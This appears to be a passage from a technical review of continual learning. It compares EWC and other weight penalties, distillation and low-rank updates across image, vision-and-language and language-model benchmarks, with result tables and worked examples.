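Liu and Chang ran the largest set of comparisons among weight penalties. They trained ResNet-18 from random weights on CIFAR-100, on 100 classes from ImageNet, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images. Each task after the first got 180 passes through its data, and each figure is the average of three runs. The table gives final accuracy, in per cent, after 5, 10 and 20 equal tasks:

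| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for one task | 20 / 10 / 5 | 20 / 10 / 5 | 20 / 10 / 5 |
| EWC | 17.8 / 10.6 / 5.5 | 20.8 / 10.6 / 5.3 | 20.2 / 11.4 / 5.3 |
| Online EWC | 26.1 / 17.5 / 11.5 | 26.6 / 12.8 / 6.3 | 24.0 / 16.8 / 11.0 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 13.1 / 9.9 / 8.0 | 17.8 / 9.1 / 4.8 | 12.1 / 7.0 / 3.8 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 29.5 / 23.4 / 13.2 | 45.3 / 24.4 / 11.5 | 20.0 / 11.6 / 7.4 |
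| EWC, reversed scores | 46.9 / 29.4 / 18.0 | 54.8 / 35.0 / 17.2 | 28.7 / 21.5 / 12.1 |

Plain EWC follows the ceiling almost exactly on all three collections. Reversing the scores while computing importance, so that confidently learned examples count, more than doubled its accuracy in most of the nine comparisons. But the improved version's accuracy still fell with every further split. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy on the classes learned before the last task must lie between 34% and 59% for five tasks, between 22% and 33% for ten, and between 14% and 19% for twenty. These ranges do not overlap, so the smaller last task is not the only cause of the fall.

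Liu and Chang give no joint-training figure. The nearest is 75.6%, which Cha, Kwak and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards More Objective Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning* for a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes together. Their training recipe was different, so the comparison is rough. EWC with reversed scores is about 21 points below that figure with five tasks, 41 with ten and 58 with twenty.

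### The baseline depends on the recipe

Plain EWC has done much better in other hands. Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2025), in *EFC++*, also trained ResNet-18 from random weights on equal splits, with five runs per method. Here are their final accuracies for plain EWC beside Liu and Chang's results, in per cent, for 10 and 20 tasks:

| Images | Plain EWC, Magistri and colleagues | Plain EWC, Liu and Chang | Reversed scores, Liu and Chang |
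|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 31.2 / 17.4 | 10.6 / 5.5 | 29.4 / 18.0 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 24.6 / 12.8 | 10.6 / 5.3 | 35.0 / 17.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.0 / 5.2 | 11.4 / 5.3 | 21.5 / 12.1 |

On CIFAR-100, plain EWC in one laboratory matched the repaired version in the other, but their settings differed. *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning* (2024), the earlier paper and the source of these EWC figures, lists λ = 5,000, the Adam optimiser and 100 passes per task. After each task, its code takes the mean of the old and new importance values, so total importance stops growing and the influence of old tasks fades, as in online EWC. Liu and Chang used plain gradient descent with momentum, starting at a high learning rate.

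The penalty strength may matter most. For CIFAR-100 images of one class, Liu and Chang found that the importances of that class's output weights summed to 0.22 under plain EWC and 41.4 with reversed scores. At the same λ, the plain penalty on those weights would be about 190 times weaker. They tested λ from 1,000 to 50,000 with reversed scores and got the best results at 10,000 to 20,000, but they report no such search for plain EWC. Some of the gain from reversing the scores on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from putting the importances on a scale that suited the chosen λ. That explanation is less convincing for the other two datasets, where EWC with reversed scores stayed well ahead of both baselines.

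### Why average accuracy looks kinder

Average incremental accuracy has a ceiling of its own for a network that knows one task. After k equal tasks, such a network scores at most 100/k per cent, and the average of these scores over the whole sequence is

$$\frac{100}{T}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{T}\right)$$

This average is 45.7% for five tasks, 29.3% for ten and 18.0% for twenty. With T tasks, the first term alone contributes 100/T percentage points, because every network gets credit for its first task before it has anything to forget.

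Liu and Chang's EWC averaged 39.0%, 27.9% and 18.1% on CIFAR-100 as the number of tasks rose to twenty, close to what a network would score if it forgot everything but the newest task each time. The 18.1% average is therefore compatible with keeping almost nothing from earlier tasks. With reversed scores, the averages were 61.5%, 46.0% and 33.5%, well above the most such a network could score, although final accuracy after twenty tasks was only 18.0%.

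### What a large first task changes

Many papers put about half the classes in the first task and divide the rest evenly among later tasks, as Liu and Chang did in their big-start runs. On CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, the network began with 50 classes and then learned either 5 tasks of 10 classes or 10 tasks of 5, or it began with 40 classes and learned 20 tasks of 3. On Tiny-ImageNet, it began with 100 of the 200 classes.

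Forgetting and freezing now have different ceilings, as in the earlier example of a frozen network, and the table's first two rows give them. Final accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, last task only | 10 / 5 / 3 | 10 / 5 / 3 | 10 / 5 / 2.5 |
| Ceiling, first task only | 50 / 50 / 40 | 50 / 50 / 40 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
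| EWC | 14.6 / 11.5 / 6.2 | 11.4 / 5.8 / 3.7 | 9.7 / 7.0 / 4.6 |
| Online EWC | 29.7 / 26.4 / 17.6 | 23.6 / 16.1 / 13.0 | 27.0 / 20.0 / 18.5 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 19.3 / 11.3 / 5.6 | 9.2 / 4.8 / 2.9 | 7.5 / 4.0 / 2.2 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 35.4 / 29.1 / 20.0 | 21.1 / 13.7 / 7.9 | 25.5 / 15.3 / 11.7 |
| EWC, reversed scores | 50.2 / 44.9 / 35.9 | 66.2 / 58.9 / 43.4 | 38.2 / 31.4 / 23.6 |

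Plain EWC lies far below the first-task ceiling and near the last-task one, so these networks forgot old classes while still learning new ones. On the ImageNet subset, EWC with reversed scores reached 66.2%. Even if it classified every image from the first 50 classes correctly, it must have classified at least 32% of the images from the later classes correctly, so it also learned some later classes.

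A large first task helps stable methods. When it contains 50 of the 100 classes, half the test consists of first-task classes, and the network has already learned features that suit many of the others. Cha and colleagues measured the second effect on ImageNet. They froze each network after its first task and retrained only its output layer on data from all 100 classes. AFC, a feature-preserving method, reached 29.9% accuracy when the first task had ten classes and 63.3% when it had fifty. A jointly trained network reached 74.3% on the same test.

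That leaves little for a later task to add, so methods that hardly change the network do well. In the full sequences, where every method also stored some old images, AFC's final accuracy rose from 54.9% with equal tasks to 67.9% with a large first task. The accuracy of Memory Aware Synapses, whose networks changed far more, rose only from 36.5% to 38.0%. Cha and colleagues recommend also reporting results on equal splits.

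In *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, Kim and Han trained a network on 500 ImageNet classes, froze everything except the output layer, and trained that layer on the other 500 classes in five steps without storing any images. At each step the softmax covered only the new classes, as in the labels trick. The network still reached 60.5% accuracy, higher than every existing method they compared except one that adds a new network for each task. The other methods stored 20 images per class. Joint training reached 70.8%.

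Magistri and colleagues' comparison with newer methods shows how much the ranking depends on the design. None of these methods stores old images. PASS and SSRE restrain changes in the network's features and keep the average features of each class. FeTrIL and FeCAM freeze the features after the first task. R-DFCIL generates synthetic images of old classes and trains on them. EFC++ restrains only the feature changes that affect old classes, then retrains the output layer on stored class statistics. Final accuracies on CIFAR-100, in per cent, were:

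| Method | 10 equal tasks | 20 equal tasks | 50 classes, then 10 tasks | 40 classes, then 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 31.2 | 17.4 | 21.1 | 13.5 |
| PASS | 30.5 | 17.4 | 53.4 | 47.5 |
| SSRE | 30.4 | 17.5 | 57.5 | 53.0 |
| FeTrIL | 34.9 | 23.3 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| FeCAM | 37.6 | 23.8 | 62.1 | 58.7 |
| R-DFCIL | 42.1 | 30.4 | 52.2 | 41.0 |
| EFC++ | 47.5 | 33.7 | 62.2 | 57.6 |

EWC tied with PASS and SSRE when the tasks were equal in size. When the first task was large, EWC trailed them by more than 30 points because, unlike them, it did not protect that task.

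Liu and Chang's supplement compares the version with reversed scores against three of these methods, using average accuracy and a single class order. It was level with them on five equal tasks, at 61.5% against 63.4% for PASS and 60.4% for FeTrIL, but fell behind on twenty, at 35.3% against 41.8% for PASS and 43.2% for FeTrIL. Liu and Chang do not present it as the state of the art, but they report that it beat iCaRL, a replay method with 20 stored images per class, by 53.5% to 50.5% over the longest sequence. That comparison used average accuracy and a large first task, which both favour methods that stay accurate on the first task.

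### Four vision-and-language tasks

Liu and Chang also tested EWC on a network that had already learned to relate images and text. It trained on four tasks in turn: answering questions about pictures (VQAv2), judging whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true (NLVR2), deciding whether an image supports a sentence (SNLI-VE), and answering multiple-choice questions that need common sense (VCR). Their forgetting measure is the share of what the network gained on a task that it later lost:

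| Task | EWC: accuracy when learned → at the end | Forgetting | Reversed scores: when learned → at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 67.9 → 18.7 | 72.5% | 67.7 → 33.6 | 50.4% |
| NLVR2 | 72.9 → 52.1 | 90.7% | 72.8 → 66.5 | 27.5% |
| SNLI-VE | 74.6 → 41.8 | 79.4% | 74.6 → 50.9 | 57.5% |
| VCR | 59.3 | – | 59.4 | – |

The 21-point drop is a 90.7% loss because a guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, and the network had gained only about 23 points above that level. Reversing the scores cut the loss to 27.5% and raised the final average over the four tasks from 43.0% to 52.6%.

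Accuracy on each new task was almost identical under both versions, so the repaired penalty's better memory did not come from learning less. The sequence therefore tests the importance estimate more cleanly than the photograph collections do. It is a weaker test of class confusion, because the network appears to choose only among each task's own answers. The forgetting figures imply starting accuracies of 50% on NLVR2 and 33% on SNLI-VE, which match guessing among those answers.

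### Five hundred tasks

*Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues, 2023) uses a generated sequence of 500 tasks, each with ten new shapes. Every shape appears at several sizes, angles and positions, and by the end the network has to tell 5,000 shapes apart. A network that knows only one task can reach at most 10% accuracy after ten tasks and 0.2% after 500.

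EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in the network's outputs on new images, all deteriorated rapidly after only ten tasks. Changing the penalty strength made no difference for the last two, and Dziadzio and colleagues report no such search for EWC. Because all three failed so early, the remaining 490 tasks provide little information about them. They are more informative about replay, which worked for a few dozen tasks with a store of 20,000 images and then declined. By the end, that store holds about four images per shape.

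As a control, Dziadzio and colleagues trained a second network on the same stream of images to work out how each shape had been moved, turned and resized from a standard version. To classify an image, they undid these changes and looked for the closest match among stored standard images, one per shape. What the network had to predict was the same in every task, and it improved over the sequence without any protection against forgetting. After 200 tasks it could tell apart 1,000 unfamiliar shapes with 95% accuracy, given one standard image of each. A long sequence therefore does not force a network to forget if what it has to predict stays the same. However, the method needs the exact size, angle and position of the shape in every training image, which photographs do not come with.

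### Telling the causes apart

Splitting the same classes into more tasks changes several things at once. With 100 classes, there are 9,900 comparisons between the images of one class and the output of another. If the softmax covers every class seen so far, training never covers 40% of these comparisons with five tasks, 45% with ten and 48% with twenty. This rise is small compared with the fall in the accuracy of EWC with reversed scores, from 46.9% to 18.0%. Over the same range, the number of classes trained together drops from 20 to 5, so the network learns less general features from each task, and the penalty is approximated 19 times instead of 4. Varying only the number of tasks does not show how much each change contributes to the fall in accuracy.

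Varying one ingredient at a time says more. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) compared networks that added outputs as classes arrived with networks that had outputs for all future classes from the start. In the second kind, as explained above, training covers the comparisons that are otherwise missing. Final class-incremental accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Split MNIST, outputs added | Split MNIST, all outputs from the start | Permuted MNIST, outputs added | Permuted MNIST, all outputs from the start |
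|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 19.8 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 92.0 |
| Online EWC | 19.8 | 19.7 | 42.6 | 86.6 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 19.7 | 20.9 | 58.5 | 79.4 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 19.5 | 20.0 | 50.8 | 73.8 |

Supplying the comparisons was nearly enough to solve permuted MNIST but had no effect on split MNIST. A likely reason is that differently shuffled images have little in common, so training on new ones hardly disturbs what the network has learned about the old ones. Ordinary digits share strokes, so training on a 9 lowers the scores the network uses to recognize an old 4.

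Retraining the output layer on all the data separates the accuracy lost to damaged features from the accuracy lost to a poor output layer. Cha and colleagues did this for a network trained with Memory Aware Synapses on ten equal ImageNet tasks, again with some stored images. Its accuracy was 36.5% with its own output layer and 58.9% with a retrained one, compared with 75.6% for joint training. About 22 points of the gap therefore came from the output layer and 17 from the features. Training with the same stored images and no penalty gave 37.2% and 56.1%, so the penalty improved the features slightly but not the network's own accuracy.

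## When weight penalties hold up better: pretrained models

Most of the failures described so far happened in networks that started from random weights. In the workshop paper *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, Smith, Tian and colleagues claim to disprove the common view that weight penalties must fail when classes accumulate and no old data are available. Their results support the narrower claim that the penalties fail from random weights but help a good deal when the network is already trained on a large image collection and the classifier stops pushing down old classes' scores.

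### Penalties combined with distillation

Smith and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with 250 passes through each task's data, and tested it on all classes together. They chose the penalty strengths on a short task sequence, which is stricter than the usual tuning on the full sequence.

One of their two additions to the usual setup was to replace the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns each score into its own yes-or-no probability. A new class can then gain probability without any old class losing it. They describe this as nearly equivalent to the labels trick, which leaves old classes out of the loss.

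The other addition was distillation. Before each new task, the researchers keep a frozen copy of the network. They then train the network on the new images to recognise the new classes while matching the copy's predictions for the old classes. This needs no old images. In a variant called feature distillation, the network is trained to match the copy's internal features rather than its predictions.

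The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. All rows use sigmoids:

| Method | Random initial weights | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| EWC alone | 7.7 | – |
| Distillation | 25.2 | 26.6 |
| Distillation and feature distillation | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Distillation and EWC | 22.7 | 31.1 |
| Distillation and a uniform penalty | 21.6 | 35.6 |

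When training started from random weights, EWC alone did no better than no protection, and adding either penalty to distillation lowered accuracy. EWC alone may have failed partly because its penalty was too weak. Even when the network had to choose only among the classes of one task, it lost 58.5 points on old tasks with EWC alone and 63.4 with no protection, whereas in other studies EWC prevents most of that loss. Adding EWC to distillation cut the same loss from 27.2 points to 7.8, so the penalty did protect old knowledge there. Final accuracy still fell because the network learned less about each new task.

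Pretraining reversed the order. EWC now added 4.5 points to distillation and the uniform penalty added 9.0. To find out why, Smith and colleagues compared the network's features on images from the first task before and after it learned the later ones. Pretraining barely changed how well the network preserved its features, but accuracy on each new task was much higher. They conclude that a pretrained network needs less plasticity because its features already suit the new classes, so a strong penalty does it little harm.

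Pretraining alone did not help, since an unprotected network scored 8.5% whether it started from pretrained or random weights. The best result, 35.6%, was well below the 56.2% that joint training reached from random weights, and joint training from pretrained weights would probably score even higher. Smith and colleagues point out that the pretrained network with a penalty beat replay with 2,000 stored images, which scored 24.0%, but their replay network was not pretrained.

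### Staying close to the pretrained weights

The penalties came much closer to joint training on ImageNet-R. Smith and colleagues used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, pretrained on ImageNet's photographs. They trained only the matrices that decide how the patches exchange information and froze most of the rest. The rivals were prompting methods, which leave the whole network frozen and learn small extra inputs for it. Final accuracies after ten tasks, in per cent, were:

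| Method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10.1 |
| Fine-tuning, with the prompting methods' classifier | 48.9 |
| EWC | 64.7 |
| Distillation with sigmoids | 66.7 |
| DualPrompt | 71.3 |
| CODA-Prompt | 75.5 |
| Uniform penalty | 76.1 |
| Joint training | 77.1 |

The uniform penalty ended one point below joint training and about the same as the best prompting method, since the 0.6-point gap between them is about the size of the spread between runs. A large part of this success comes from changing the classifier. Leaving old classes out of the softmax while the network trains on a new task, as the prompting methods do, raised plain fine-tuning by 39 points, and the uniform penalty then added another 27.

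Surprisingly, EWC scored 11 points below the uniform penalty. Average forgetting was nearly the same, at 1.6 points for EWC and 1.7 for the uniform penalty, so the gap came from what the network learned. Smith and colleagues attribute it to timing. EWC has no importance values until the first task ends, so the network can drift away from its pretrained weights during that task. The uniform penalty doesn't need importance values and can hold the network near those weights from the start. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the importance values from that of the starting time because it changes both.

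### Low-rank updates

EWC's two stored numbers per weight triple the memory that a large pretrained network needs. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (February 2026), by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, reduces this by combining EWC with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it, which it writes as the product of two thin matrices:

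$$W = W_0 + AB$$

A typical matrix in the vision transformer has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 entries. With rank 10, A has 768 rows and 10 columns, and B has 10 rows and 768 columns. Together they have 15,360 trainable numbers, about 2.6% as many as the full matrix.

At the start of each task, Zheng and colleagues set A to zero and B to random values. The product AB is then zero, so the network computes exactly what it did before. During training, AB is the displacement of the weights from where the last task left them, and the frozen weights serve as the anchor. The loss for task t is

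$$L_t(A,B)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\big[(AB)_{ij}\big]^2$$

After each task, the method adds AB to the frozen weights, updates the importance values F with a fading factor of 0.9, and starts again with a new A and B. This is online EWC applied to a low-rank update. Its storage stays constant as tasks accumulate, whereas most rival methods store a separate update for each task.

### Why importance belongs to the product

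A simpler design would give each entry of A and B its own importance, as if they were ordinary weights. This goes wrong because the network never uses A or B alone. A single weight w = ab shows the problem. Let a and b both be 1 and let w have importance 1. By the chain rule, the importance of a is b² = 1 and the importance of b is a² = 1. With λ = 1, the two designs respond to changes as follows:

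| Change | Resulting change in w | Penalty on w | Penalties on a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b both rise by 0.1 | +0.21 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| a rises by 0.1, b falls by 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.010 |

Separate penalties on A and B are half as large as they should be when the factors work together and 200 times too large when they cancel. The diagonal penalty made the same kind of error in the earlier example with two interacting weights. Zheng and colleagues prove that, in general, separate penalties differ from the correct one by a term that couples A and B, which separate importances leave out.

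They tested the alternatives on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is larger than the usual ImageNet. Their stability score is 100 minus the average percentage by which each task's accuracy fell from its peak. Their plasticity score is accuracy on each task just after training, as a percentage of the accuracy of a network fine-tuned on that task alone.

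| Importance values | Final accuracy | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 83.0 | 87.6 | 98.9 |
| Uniform | 83.0 | 92.3 | 94.6 |
| Computed once, in advance, on all tasks' data | 83.9 | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| Separate for A and B | 86.4 | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| For the product AB | 87.9 | 94.5 | 98.0 |

Using the product scored 1.5 points higher than using separate importances, mostly because the network learned new tasks better. The importances computed in advance did poorly even though they used data from future tasks.

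The uniform penalty gave no improvement in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but it was clearly better in Smith and colleagues' tests. The two experiments differ in the benchmark, the pretraining data and the set of trainable weights, and Zheng and colleagues report no search for the best strength of the uniform penalty. A low-rank update may also limit drift during the first task, which would remove the uniform penalty's early advantage. Each penalty did better in one of the two settings, so neither is clearly better for pretrained networks.

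The method of estimating the Fisher mattered much less. Computing it exactly on 500 examples, as van de Ven had recommended, gave 88.3% with λ = 10⁵, while the empirical Fisher gave 87.9% with λ = 10⁷. On ImageNet-R, also with low-rank updates, Wiest's normalised importance scored 2.0 points higher than EWC.

### Five, ten and twenty tasks

Zheng and colleagues also cut two benchmarks into 5 and 20 tasks. Final accuracies, in per cent, were:

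| Benchmark and method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, low-rank update only | 87.2 | 83.0 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100, with EWC penalty | 90.0 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet-R, low-rank update only | 70.2 | 64.9 | 56.2 |
| ImageNet-R, with EWC penalty | 76.4 | 72.9 | 70.2 |

Accuracy still falls as the tasks get smaller, but far more slowly than in networks trained from random weights. On CIFAR-100, it falls by 4.5 points here, while accuracy with the best penalty in Liu and Chang's experiments fell from 46.9% to 18.0% over the same range. A network that remembered only one task could not produce these scores. With 20 tasks on CIFAR-100, a final accuracy of 85.5% implies at least 84.7% on the classes from the first 19 tasks.

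The penalty also helps more as the number of tasks grows. On CIFAR-100 it added 2.8 points with five tasks, 4.9 with ten and 10.7 with twenty. On ImageNet-R it added 6.2, 8.0 and 14.0 points.

The comparison with joint training covers two more benchmarks. DomainNet has 345 classes of objects in six visual styles, such as sketches and photographs, and the researchers split it into five tasks. ImageNet-A has photographs from 200 ImageNet classes that standard networks often misclassify, in ten tasks. The strongest rival on ImageNet-R was *CL-LoRA*, a method that combines one low-rank update shared by all tasks with separate ones for each task. The table gives final accuracy, in per cent, averaged over five runs:

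| Method | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.1 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 32.9 |
| Low-rank update only | 83.0 | 69.8 | 64.9 | 40.0 |
| Low-rank update with EWC penalty | 87.9 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 59.9 |
| Shared and separate updates (CL-LoRA) | 87.7 | 71.1 | 78.7 | 57.6 |
| Joint training | 92.8 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 65.0 |

The penalised network came within 3 to 5 points of joint training on three of the four benchmarks and had the highest accuracy of any sequential method on those three, although its lead on CIFAR-100 was smaller than the spread between runs. On the fourth, ImageNet-R, CL-LoRA beat it by almost 6 points, and CODA-Prompt (74.1%), BiLoRA (74.3%) and InfLoRA (74.4%) also did better. BiLoRA and InfLoRA are low-rank methods that reduce interference by controlling the directions of new updates.

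The penalised network's shortfall on ImageNet-R came from learning new classes less well, not from forgetting old ones. Its plasticity score was 93.2, against 97.3 for InfLoRA, but its stability score was higher, at 95.6 against 92.7. Zheng and colleagues used the same λ on all four benchmarks, so a smaller one might have helped here.

### Which outputs the network trains

The previous sections traced much of the forgetting of old classes to the output layer, so these results depend on what the network does with old outputs during a new task. Zheng and colleagues do not specify whether their softmax covers every class seen so far or only the new ones. Their loss formula sums over the classes that the task's examples come from, which suggests only the new ones.

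The scores without protection against forgetting also support this. Plain fine-tuning reached 60.4% on ImageNet-R, while Smith and colleagues got 10.1% from fine-tuning with an ordinary classifier and 48.9% when they left old classes out. The papers used different training recipes, so this is an inference.

If the networks with and without the penalty used the same classifier, the gains of 8.0 points on ImageNet-R and 19.9 on ImageNet-A come from the penalty. The classifier, whichever it was, could still explain why the unprotected network already did so well.

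The 73% test accuracy is also striking if the network trains only its new outputs, because it would never have trained on about 90% of the comparisons it has to make. ImageNet-R's 200 classes give 39,800 comparisons between the images of one class and the output of another. With ten tasks of 20 classes, the network would train on only the 3,800 between classes in the same task.

### Why pretraining helps

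Most of those comparisons must hold because the pretrained features already separate the classes. As described earlier, the model need not confuse old and new classes in that case.

The benchmarks make this condition easy to meet. All 200 classes in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are ImageNet classes, so the pretrained network had already been trained on labelled photographs of them, and most of the everyday objects in CIFAR-100 and DomainNet also appear in ImageNet-21K. The output layer still has to learn these classes, but the pretrained features mostly cover them already. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well weight penalties work on classes that the pretraining data did not cover, such as unusual medical images or factory defects.

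Pretrained features help only if they survive later training. Smith and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-18 fell to 8.5% with no protection. A penalty that preserves features helps much more when those features are useful. When a network starts from random weights, the first task teaches it only what separates that task's classes, and the penalty then preserves features that may not suit the next task.

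Pretrained weights also need to change less, and a low-rank update itself limits how they can change. When Zheng and colleagues varied the rank without any penalty, cutting it from 10 to 1 raised final accuracy on ImageNet-R from 66.3% to 68.4%. Stability rose by 6 points and plasticity fell by 3.

The quadratic penalty is more accurate when the weights move less. In the earlier yes/no model, which ends task A with p = 0.9 at θ = 2.2, moving θ down by 0.5 raises the real loss by 0.0129. The quadratic predicts 0.0113, or 88% of that increase. For the larger move from p = 0.9 to p = 0.1, it predicted only half of the increase.

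Zheng and colleagues' test of the fading factor suggests that old tasks have a lot in common for a pretrained network. Protecting the weights that mattered for the last task apparently also protects most of what the earlier ones needed. With a factor of 0, which keeps only the most recent task's importance, accuracy on CIFAR-100 after ten tasks was still 86.6%, compared with 87.5% at the usual setting of 0.9 and 83.0% with no penalty. Factors from 0.3 to 0.7 did slightly better, at about 88.1%, though these figures come from a single random seed.

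### Importance values that go out of date

Zheng and colleagues name two main limits of their approach. One is that importance estimates get worse as the sequence gets longer, because the learner can't recompute them without the old data.

They measured this on CIFAR-100 with 10 and 20 tasks, using the old data to recompute the importance of every weight after each new task. The overall size of an old task's importance values fluctuated around its original level. They then compared the accumulated importance with the original values for each of the first three tasks. The cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest values, gradually declined. The rank correlation, which compares only the ordering of the weights, declined much less. The weights that mattered most for old tasks mostly stayed the same, but how much they mattered changed.

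Part of the decline in cosine similarity would occur even with perfect estimates, because the accumulated importance is a sum over all tasks so far and resembles any single task's importance less as tasks are added. Recomputing importance with old data at each stage kept the estimates more stable, which suggests that staleness accounts for some of the decline, but a method that does this is no longer data-free.

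The other limit is that the right rank may depend on how hard the dataset is, and it is not known in advance. Rank 10 suits CIFAR-100, but a harder benchmark may need a larger update to learn each task. Rank had a modest effect in the reported tests. Raising it from 1 to 10 gained 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.5 on ImageNet-R, and raising it to 16 slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R.

### Language models

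The evidence from language models is weaker. Zheng and colleagues applied the same method to text classification, training a model on one dataset after another in three different orders. They list five datasets, covering news, product reviews and encyclopedia topics, but the task orders in their appendix use four. The main rival, O-LoRA, gives each task its own low-rank update and keeps it at right angles to the earlier ones. Average accuracies, in per cent, were:

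| Model | O-LoRA | TreeLoRA | EWC on a shared low-rank update |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 75.0 | – | 76.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 60.0 | 60.3 | 63.1 |

EWC was ahead on average for both models, but the table has no results for an unprotected model or for joint training, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. Task order mattered more than the method. O-LoRA's accuracy on the smaller model ranged from 55.7% to 67.3% across the three orders.

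A larger comparison from October 2026 includes the unprotected baseline. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, trained four language models on the eight tasks of TRACE, which include science questions, meeting summaries, code completion and arithmetic. Each task had 1,000 training examples. They ran EWC on all of the model's weights, as they did with distillation and replay, and compared these with low-rank updates and with their own method, SVC. SVC splits each weight matrix into simple components and lets only some of them change direction. The table gives average performance over the eight tasks at the end, further averaged over three task orders:

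| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 29.7 | 17.3 | 34.3 | 48.3 |
| EWC, all weights | 34.7 | 18.4 | 38.1 | 47.8 |
| Distillation, all weights | 29.0 | 12.0 | 26.2 | 36.1 |
| Replay throughout training | 42.6 | 27.7 | 41.0 | 50.1 |
| Low-rank updates, no protection | 40.8 | 44.2 | 51.2 | 47.8 |
| SVC | 49.8 | 47.3 | 53.7 | 57.2 |

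EWC beat plain fine-tuning in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task order, by about 2 points on average. The effect was erratic, ranging on Llama 3 from 6 points worse in one task order to 17 points better in another. Low-rank updates with no penalty helped far more than EWC on three of the four models.

EWC also failed to protect what the models had learned in pretraining. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 averaged 3.4% after plain fine-tuning on the eight tasks, 4.0% with EWC and 34.1% with low-rank updates. This fits Smith and colleagues' point about timing. EWC's importance values come only from the tasks in the sequence, so they don't reflect which weights hold pretrained knowledge, and no penalty applies while the model learns the first task.

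Wang and colleagues did not combine EWC with low-rank updates, the design that worked for images. Wiest combined them on three TRACE tasks, and EWC scored the same as no protection. Together, the three studies give little evidence that a weight penalty adds much to a low-rank update in language models, although the one that reports a lead over rival methods did not test an unprotected model.

### What other data-free additions supply

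A penalty keeps the network's features roughly where they were. It does not stop training from lowering old scores, and it does not compare old images with new classes. Other additions that need no old images fill these gaps:

| Addition | What the learner stores | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Training only the new outputs | Nothing | No downward push on old classes' scores |
| Distillation | A copy of the previous network | Old classes' scores stay steady on new images |
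| Class averages | One list of feature values per class | A stand-in for old images when new classes arrive |
| Feature statistics | One matrix for all old images | A record of how old images should score on any future class |

Distillation works on the output layer as well as the features, which explains why it helped a network trained from random weights when EWC did not. If a new photograph of a wolf gets a probability of 0.3 for the old class "dog", the usual softmax loss pushes that probability towards 0. Distillation trains the network to keep it at 0.3. But distillation uses only new images, so it cannot train the network to give an old photograph of a dog a low score for "wolf".

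Distillation also needs a suitable classifier. Smith and colleagues combined it with EWC and got 7.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a softmax, compared with 22.7% with sigmoids. The softmax loss on new images apparently outweighed the distillation loss, which is meant to keep old scores steady.

Class averages address the comparison that distillation misses. After each task, the learner stores the average feature values of each class. It can assign a test image to the class with the nearest average, or use the averages as substitute examples when it trains the output layer. For a network with 768 features and 200 classes, the averages take up about 0.6 megabytes. Smith and colleagues caution that the strongest methods of this kind also use heavy image augmentation and a large first task, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from reduced forgetting rather than better features.

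With frozen features, a learner can go further and recover joint training of the output layer exactly. Let h be an image's features, and train each output vector a by squared error so that h · a is 1 for images of its class and 0 for all others. For a class that has not appeared yet, the loss over all old images is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{\text{old}}(h\cdot a)^2=\tfrac12\,a^\top\Big(\sum_{\text{old}}hh^\top\Big)a$$

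The learner needs to keep only the matrix in brackets, whose size doesn't depend on the number of images or classes. The expression is a quadratic penalty with the full Hessian and an anchor at zero. As shown earlier, a single penalty loses nothing in this case.

For example, suppose an old image has features (1, 0.5) and a new one has (0.5, 1). The smallest output vector that gives the new image a score of 1 is (0.4, 0.8), which also gives the old image a score of 0.8 for the wrong class. The stored matrix adds a penalty of 0.32 for this. Training on the new image's loss and this penalty together moves the vector to (−0.67, 1.33), which scores the new image at 1 and the old one at 0, without using the old image itself.

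*LoRanPAC* (Peng et al.) is a related method for pretrained networks that uses no weight penalty. It expands the pretrained features into a larger random set, which makes classes easier to separate, and keeps a compressed summary that it updates with each task. It handles hundreds of tasks, and Peng et al. prove that its training and test errors stay small.

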